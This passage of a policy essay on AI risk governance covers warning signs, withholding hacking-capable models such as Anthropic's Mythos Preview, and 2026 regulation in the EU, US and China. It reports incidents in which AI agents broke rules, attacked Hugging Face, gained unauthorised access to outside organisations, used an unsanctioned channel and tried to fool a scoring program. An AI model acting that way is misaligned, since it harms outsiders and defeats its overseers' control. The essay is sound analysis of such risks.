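| Cyberattack | Often, but not deaths or leaked records | Usually |
| Dependence on chatbots | Partly | Yes, but they are easy to miss |
| Engineered pathogen | No | Perhaps not |
| Loss of control | It depends how much control is lost | Disputed |

Fraud suits monitoring best. A bank that sees a new trick work on 50 customers can repay them and warn the rest.

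Smaller cyberattacks also seem to give warning before a catastrophe, because criminals attack targets of every size and most victims recover. In April 2025 Narayanan thought the world was "in a pretty good place" on cybersecurity. He and Kapoor now single out hacking as an urgent risk, partly because agents can carry it out by themselves. If thousands of agents used the same unknown flaw on the same night, the first case anyone noticed could be very large.

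Small cases of dependence on chatbots came before the serious ones, but they still surprised people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few observers expected AI companions to become so common. No single conversation looks like an emergency, and people can disagree for years about whether the conversations are harmful overall. Someone can give up a chatbot, but the worst cases end in suicide.

An engineered pathogen is the hardest case for monitoring. A failed attempt to make one sickens nobody and may leave no record, so the first visible harm from a contagious virus could be an epidemic. Narayanan agrees that the world is badly prepared for pandemics, though he's unsure how much AI adds to the risk. Cotra asked him what should happen if a randomised trial found that AI could talk ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped earlier tests would reveal the danger before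 it reached that point, and he would rather tighten the screening of materials than stop AI development. But he could imagine supporting "some version of a pause" if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers, which it wouldn't if open models were just as good.

In that exchange, both took the warning from an experiment rather than a small outbreak. When a hazard has no small cases to monitor, the warning has to come from testing.

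Loss of control covers too wide a range to have one place in the table. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, plots 12 scenarios from the literature by how severe and lasting they would be, and divides them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The scales are arbitrary and use economic damage as a stand-in, so the chart organises the scenarios but doesn't measure them. It does explain some of the disagreement. There have been plenty of small, reversible cases, in which an agent breaks a rule until someone shuts it down. The open question is whether larger and larger cases will appear before one in which nobody can shut the agent down.

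The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to turn such cases into a warning scale. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels. At Level 0 nobody has seen worrying behaviour, and at Level 1 it has appeared only in research. Level 4 means widespread incidents in real use, with measurable harm and evidence that the systems are hiding what they do. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts recent incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated cases in real use or several research findings that point the same way.

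A shared scale is useful, but this one rises with what people observe. A system that was good at hiding would leave little evidence, so the reading could stay low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* raises the worry that people might lose control so gradually that they don't notice until it's too late, which is the opposite of the AI Futures Project's worry. There would be many small cases, none bad enough to make anybody act.

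### Why people may ignore a warning

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, but scientists took roughly another 80 years to reach something like a consensus (Cotra 2026, *Science and speculation*). Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people who start with different beliefs can accept the verdict. This caution is valuable, and Cotra has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's reluctance to base policy on guessed probabilities, despite disagreeing with them about the danger. But the caution also makes science slow, which matters a great deal if AI is improving quickly.

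The AI Futures Project uses an example that unfolded faster, the coronavirus pandemic. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. Some people extrapolated from its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others discounted that warning, noting that very bad outcomes are rare and that the forecast depended on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such scares often come to nothing, as with Halley's Comet in 1910.

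False alarms are a good reason not to react fully to every incident. Suppose 50 alarming AI incidents occur each year and only one is a true forerunner of a catastrophe. An official who treats them all as emergencies will be wrong 49 times and may soon have no budget or credibility left. Ignoring them all would be right 98% of the time, but the official would miss the forerunner.

Acting on a warning also threatens somebody's interests. Narayanan recalled the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill he considered relatively weak. It still drew joint opposition from powerful companies protecting their interests and scholars who objected on principle to government overreach. He expects stronger measures to meet stronger opposition.

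Near misses are especially easy to explain away. The vessel incident happened in the spring, but the public didn't hear about it until September. Because it didn't lead to a war, one officer could see it as a reason to keep chatbots away from such decisions, and another could see it as proof that the existing checks work.

Some warnings do lead to action. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Automated trading probably contributed. The episode led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Everyone could see the crash happen, and regulators had the power to order a fairly cheap fix. By contrast, OpenAI's rogue agents were at first visible mainly to OpenAI.

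## How much time does withholding a model buy?

A warning helps only if people have time to act on it. A company or government can create some of that time by withholding a model while defenders prepare. Someone who cares mainly about resilience can accept this argument for a release gate, because the gate only has to delay the spread of a capability, not prevent it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner expects it to end because matching a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even as the best models cost more and more to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this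 to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay its end, for example by keeping the most capable models private for a while. Another is to start it sooner by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner counts trials of how much AI helps people make bioweapons as part of this forecasting work. A capability test can therefore gain time without restricting anybody, as long as someone acts on the result.

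*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, also treats adaptation as a complement to controls on AI capabilities. Adaptation here means reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread to a given extent.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. The buffers may be too short if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument covers only misuse, because Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

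### The delay and what defenders do with it

The value of a delay depends on its length and on how fast defenders work during it. Suppose defenders fix the same share of the remaining weak systems every month:

share still weak = (1 − share fixed each month)^months

| Share fixed each month | Still weak after 18 days | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| 8% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
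| 16% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

If 8% of the remaining weak systems are repaired each month, doubling the delay from three months to six lowers the share still weak from 78% to 61%. Doubling the repair rate but keeping the three-month delay lowers it to 59%.

The benefit of withholding a model also depends on who fixes the weak systems. Suppose one system in ten belongs to an organisation with early access to the new model, which lets it fix 30% of its remaining weak systems each month, while everyone else continues at 8%. After three months, 74% of all systems are still weak, compared with 78% without early access. Early access does much more good if the organisations that get it write software that everyone else uses.

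### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April, Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

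At the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in three. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better. Anthropic's forecast was still much too optimistic, although AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5.

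The delay may have continued after that point, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of its model and gave looser versions only to vetted defenders. A criminal couldn't simply buy access to the model's full abilities. But the delay now depended on two companies' restrictions, either of which could fail.

Anthropic relaxed its restriction after about nine weeks. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as a newer model, Mythos 5, but stronger safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of, including itself, had built safeguards good enough for such a release. Testers had by then been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, so Anthropic may have been close to finishing them. But defenders who planned around Anthropic's statement would have expected more time than they got.

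Defenders varied widely in what they did with those months. Companies that could fix their own code did well. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. The table compares its figures from May, some of which Openwall (2026) preserved in a mailing-list post, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

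| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 of the reported flaws a month, or roughly 3% of the average backlog, and the backlog tripled. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear it, even if nobody reported another flaw. These figures are rough because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its count of reports and may not know about every patch.

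Many of the unpatched reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the software project cURL. Stenberg received 45 reports, and of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. So the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, but false reports use up time that volunteers need for the real ones. In May several maintainers had already told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

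*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, credits the project with only 217 fixes. It counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds most details of a flaw until a waiting period has passed. The figure of 629 covers every patch that Anthropic knows landed after it sent a report, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The larger figure is probably closer to the actual number of fixes, but neither figure measures how many users have installed the patches.

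Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That may be true, but the number would also be low if people had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

### The June holds

Anthropic chose the April restriction itself, but the government imposed the next one. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company couldn't reliably tell foreign users from domestic ones in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed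 online.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why a hosted AI model fits the rules less well. Under US rules, giving a foreigner on American soil access to controlled technology can count as an export, but only if that access "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's parameters or code.

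The export rules don't normally treat potential access as a release, although the government might reply that a foreign laboratory could ask the model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. The rules also exclude compiled software from the provision about foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. One provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for an order covering every foreigner. One company had sued by 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

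As far as outsiders could tell, the evidence was also thin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them too.

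Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but independent experts were also unconvinced. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, who had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the concern. Stamos said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, but nobody outside could check it.

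Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). For a few days, these institutions could therefore use the more dangerous version, while no one could use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, and customers got Fable back the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

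Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised at the same time to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. These promises may be the most useful results of the episode. The 18-day delay gave defenders very little time. If they fix 8% of weak systems a month, they would have fixed about 5% in that period. The commerce secretary said that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic on Fable, but that work wouldn't by itself repair anyone's network.

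For OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, the government instead asked for a delay before the launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Earlier that month an executive order had set out a voluntary framework for vetting models before release, but officials hadn't finished developing it. On 26 June OpenAI announced that only about 20 government-approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. It expected a broader release within weeks.

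This was closer to what Toner has in mind, since a few defenders could use the model before everyone else. How much that helped depends on who the defenders were. A company that makes an operating system can protect a billion devices, while a bank mostly protects itself. OpenAI didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't judge how much early access helped.

### The autumn attacks

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attackers' use of AI since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. Resold access is a problem for any staged release, because each approved customer adds an account that a criminal might steal or rent.

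Reported data breaches also rose steeply in Japan. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) says the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate therefore rose at least roughly eightfold. Many of these breaches may have involved AI, but a count of reports can't show how many.

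The centre's other findings make it doubtful that the buffer that began in April ended in September, after about five months. It said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Attackers who repeat known methods on a larger scale don't need a model that discovers new flaws, so they might have done much the same even if Mythos Preview had never existed.

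The findings also suggest that most victims weren't short of time. In May, Anthropic advised defenders to take measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good logs, and admitted that none of this advice was new. An organisation that had ignored such advice for years probably wouldn't have followed it during another three months of delay. Such an organisation would be below even the 3% row in the table above.

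This is good evidence for spending more on basic defences, but weaker evidence that withholding models is useless. The centre could assess only the attacks it knew about, and a novel attack is more likely to go unnoticed. Restrictions might also have kept the most capable models away from these attackers, which would help explain why their methods were so familiar.

### How far behind open models are

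No company can withhold an ability for long once someone else publishes an open-weight model that has it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the delay at a few months at most, but they didn't measure it. The research group Epoch AI measured the lag between closed and open-weight models in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (October 2025). It rated models on an index that combines many benchmarks and compared when each type reached similar scores.

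That estimate predates Mythos Preview, so it is only a rough guide to 2026. It also averages many abilities, and the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter. If developers tune open models to do well on popular benchmarks, the scores will make the gap look smaller than it is in practice.

People who argue about the length of the buffer often have different end points in mind:

| The buffer ends when | Approximate length | Basis |
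|---|---|---|
| Another company has a similar model | 3 weeks | GPT-5.5 after Mythos Preview |
| The public can use such a model with safeguards | 9 weeks | Fable 5 after Mythos Preview |
| An open-weight model catches up | 3 months | Epoch AI's average in 2025 |
| The ability runs on a home computer | 2 years | Toner's rough figure |

For most misuse, the third row is probably the most relevant, since a criminal can rent computers but can't easily remove the safeguards from a hosted model. Three months isn't much time. In October, Infosecurity Magazine cited the ratings company Moody's as saying that organisations typically take that long to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting. An organisation that learned of a flaw on the first day of an average buffer would finish patching it at about the time the buffer ran out. Flaws that took longer to find, or needed a volunteer to write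 the patch first, would still be open.

### What holding back costs

Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions deprive defenders of tools, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose defenders could fix 12% of the remaining weak systems each month with the new model, but only 8% without it. After three months, 68% would still be weak with the model, compared with 78% without it. Withholding the model from everyone for three months would therefore leave about ten more of every hundred initially weak systems exposed when the restriction ended. The restriction could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough attacks while it lasted.

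Project Glasswing tried to avoid this problem by giving some defenders access, but it had room for only about 200 organisations, even after the June expansion. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The schools, small hospitals and local governments with the weakest defences were the least likely to be included, although they benefit when their suppliers fix shared software.

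Withholding a model also deprives ordinary users of it. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom presumably did not want it for hacking. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

Whoever controls access to a model also decides which businesses get ahead. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was choosing company by company who could use the newest model, with no law or oversight. The problem was worse because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That doesn't show that the June order was political, but without published criteria,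 a company can't tell whether officials have restricted its product because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company.

Private restrictions create a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, and a software firm left out of the project had no one to appeal to. The problem is milder because customers refused by one developer are free to go to another, whereas a government can restrict every developer.

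### What nobody could observe

None of these cases shows how much harm the delays prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have caused a disaster in May, or thousands more defenders might have used it to fix flaws that are still open. The count of 629 patches is compatible with either possibility.

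The Firefox results are the most impressive evidence from Glasswing, but they show how good the model is at finding flaws, not what withholding it achieved. Mozilla could have fixed the same 271 flaws if everyone had had the model, although it would have been racing against attackers. Measuring the value of the head start would require knowing how many of those flaws attackers would have found first.

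Anthropic didn't choose at random which organisations got access in April and which in June. The first group included companies with large security teams and the second brought in more water and power suppliers, so a difference in how many attacks the two groups suffered could have many causes besides when they got access.

The 18 days without Fable are even less informative. Attackers still had GPT-5.5 and open models, and the number of attacks varies enough from week to week to hide a small effect.

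## How current rules divide the work

The US government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline in June 2026. No American AI statute lets an official stop a model because of a test result. Most of the main rules, shown here as of early December 2026, either require companies to disclose information or ask them to.

| Rule | Before release | During internal use | After release | Power to stop a model |
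|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Risk assessment and a report to the regulator | Disputed | Serious incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Published safety framework; a report on each new model by its release | Risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; fines of up to $1 million |
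| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on file | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None based on risk; fines of up to $3 million |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary federal review of up to 30 days | None | Help for defenders, no duties for developers | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | The same | The same | None |
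| China's rules on generative AI | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Little | Duty to correct and report illegal content | Officials can suspend a service |

### Europe's report without a permit

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

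According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code must send a report on a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market. The company doesn't have to wait for approval. It commits to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, but it sets its own criteria and decides whether it has met them.

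After release, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They can have up to 15 days for other serious incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. This is sensible because victims may notice attacks that the developer can't see.

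The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents from a developer. The Commission can also evaluate the developer's model, and if that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request safeguards. Article 93 also lets it request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these requests, generally up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

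### A test that harmed outsiders

The first dispute over these powers concerns internal testing. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a case in which an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three other organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December.

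Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to experiments on unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The European Commission says in its guidance that the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models on the EU market. On this reading, the Act does not cover an experiment on an unreleased model, even if the experiment goes badly.

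The Commission has at least three possible replies. It could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions" and that Hugging Face is a real company. But the phrase most naturally describes a planned trial, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents contained. The Commission would have a stronger argument if a company ran the test on a model it already sold in Europe, because the exclusion would no longer apply to that model. It could also avoid the question by investigating how the companies manage the risks of their released models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, all of which matter for released models too.

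Timing is another difficulty. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

The exemption rightly spares researchers from having to satisfy a product regulator before every experiment, and it leaves other laws in place, including those against hacking. But treating research separately from the market made more sense when an unreleased model couldn't attack anyone. If the exemption covers tests that harm outsiders, the Act's main safety duties begin only after the stage at which the most serious known loss-of-control incidents happened.

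### California, New York and Illinois

American states address internal use more directly. California's SB 53, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, respond to test results and manage the risks of internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a slightly stricter version of this reporting rule, because the state must agree to any other schedule.

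Neither state tells a company where to set its thresholds. Both can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise not to release a model above some threshold has legal force while it remains in the framework. The company can remove the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. These laws allow changes like Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. A developer might also reasonably keep its promises vague to reduce the risk of a fine.

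New York's law includes a disclosure requirement that is closer to company registration than to a release gate. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no test results. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

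The incident rules set short deadlines but are narrow in scope. In both states, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither kind of harm. It might still qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did use a message board the company hadn't sanctioned, and they tried to fool the scoring program. But this category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so lawyers could also dispute whether the attack qualifies.

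The two laws require reports of disasters and of one kind of deception, but of few other near misses. This is a serious weakness if smaller incidents are supposed to give warning before a catastrophe. Outside researchers won't learn much from the reports, because both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

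Another gap comes from the definition of a frontier model. Both states define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. If the company counts computing power as the laws do, neither law would require a report on those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

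Illinois has added outside audits through a law signed on 6 July, which Dunne (2026) describes as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set, after California's and New York's. The audits start in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether a company has followed its own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass. New York originally included a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations.

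AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this general approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that transparency holds companies to their own commitments. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it is less persuasive when a company can weaken its commitments before being held to them.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval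 before release.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the total delay could be longer than a month. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* says that the government had considered 90 days, and that companies may find the review hard to refuse in practice. The directive against Anthropic, which came ten days after the order, gave companies good reason to think refusing would be hard.

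The same order also supports resilience. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. As written, the order combines some early access for the government with help for defenders who would otherwise miss out, which is what supporters of an adaptation buffer want.

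The accord of 29 September covers how companies supervise themselves, through voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House announced deadlines in December, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies have also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

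Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, even though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Until it does, a company can miss a deadline it promised to meet without breaking the law.

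### Anthropic's draft bill and the word "imminent"

Congress could replace much of this arrangement. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

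Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

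A court hearing would have been useful in June, when officials cut off everyone's access to a model on evidence that outsiders found weak. A hearing would also keep such decisions within the normal process of government, which matters to Kapoor and Narayanan. The bill would give the government the power to block models, which no current AI statute does.

A capability test can almost never show that harm is imminent. Suppose testers find that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and experts put the chance that somebody succeeds within two years at 1%. Many people would want to delay the release, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm was not imminent. Stronger evidence might be a known group with materials and a plan, but by the time that evidence appeared, the model would probably be in use, and if its weights were public, a court order would come too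 late.

The bill would also require the government to prove the danger, reversing the burden of proof that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. As a compromise, the government could impose a short hold based on a test result but would have to persuade a judge before extending it. This would prevent the release from going ahead during the dispute.

Rather than wait for a statute, four nonprofits have asked a court to freeze frontier AI development because of cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, according to Nagle (2026) in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

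### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring AI models to pass a test before release, though mostly to control their content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A technical standard published in 2024 to support these assessments set numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90% of a model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions had to be acceptable. Much of the test concerned political and other prohibited content, so a high score was little evidence of whether a model could hack a hospital. The measures also cover only services offered to the public, not a company's internal research.

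China's rules may change. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Those standards could cover training and internal use, but the announcement doesn't yet require developers to do anything.

### What happens after a bad result

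These rules give test results much less force than readers might expect from the argument over release gates. China's pass marks could keep a service offered to the public off the market, mainly because of its content. The European code and the state laws mostly hold a company to a standard it wrote itself. Under the June order, a model that scores high on the government's hacking test becomes eligible for a review that the developer can decline. Only the European Commission has a clear power to seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose model because of systemic risk, and it hadn't yet opened a formal investigation under the Act's new powers.

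According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks. Disclosure is also the easiest thing to agree on, because it helps both people who want release gates and people who want better data on harm. But none of these rules clearly requires a developer to change its tests or thresholds when an incident shows that they missed something.

The European code comes nearest to requiring companies to revise their tests after an incident. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an outline for companies based on the code, includes a section on the events that should trigger a reassessment of the whole framework. Under the code, a serious incident or near miss can be one of these events if it suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable, but the company decides what to change. California and New York require companies to describe their criteria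 for updates, but those criteria need not include incidents. China's measures require a provider to correct a model that produces illegal content, for instance by training it further, but this does not necessarily correct the test that the model passed.

A stronger rule could give a developer 60 days after a serious incident to show that its existing tests would have caught the problem, or to add one that would have. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy after a 2025 update made its model too flattering, though no law required it to. Under the same rule, the attack on Hugging Face would have meant testing large groups of agents together, and the company would have had to report the attack first.

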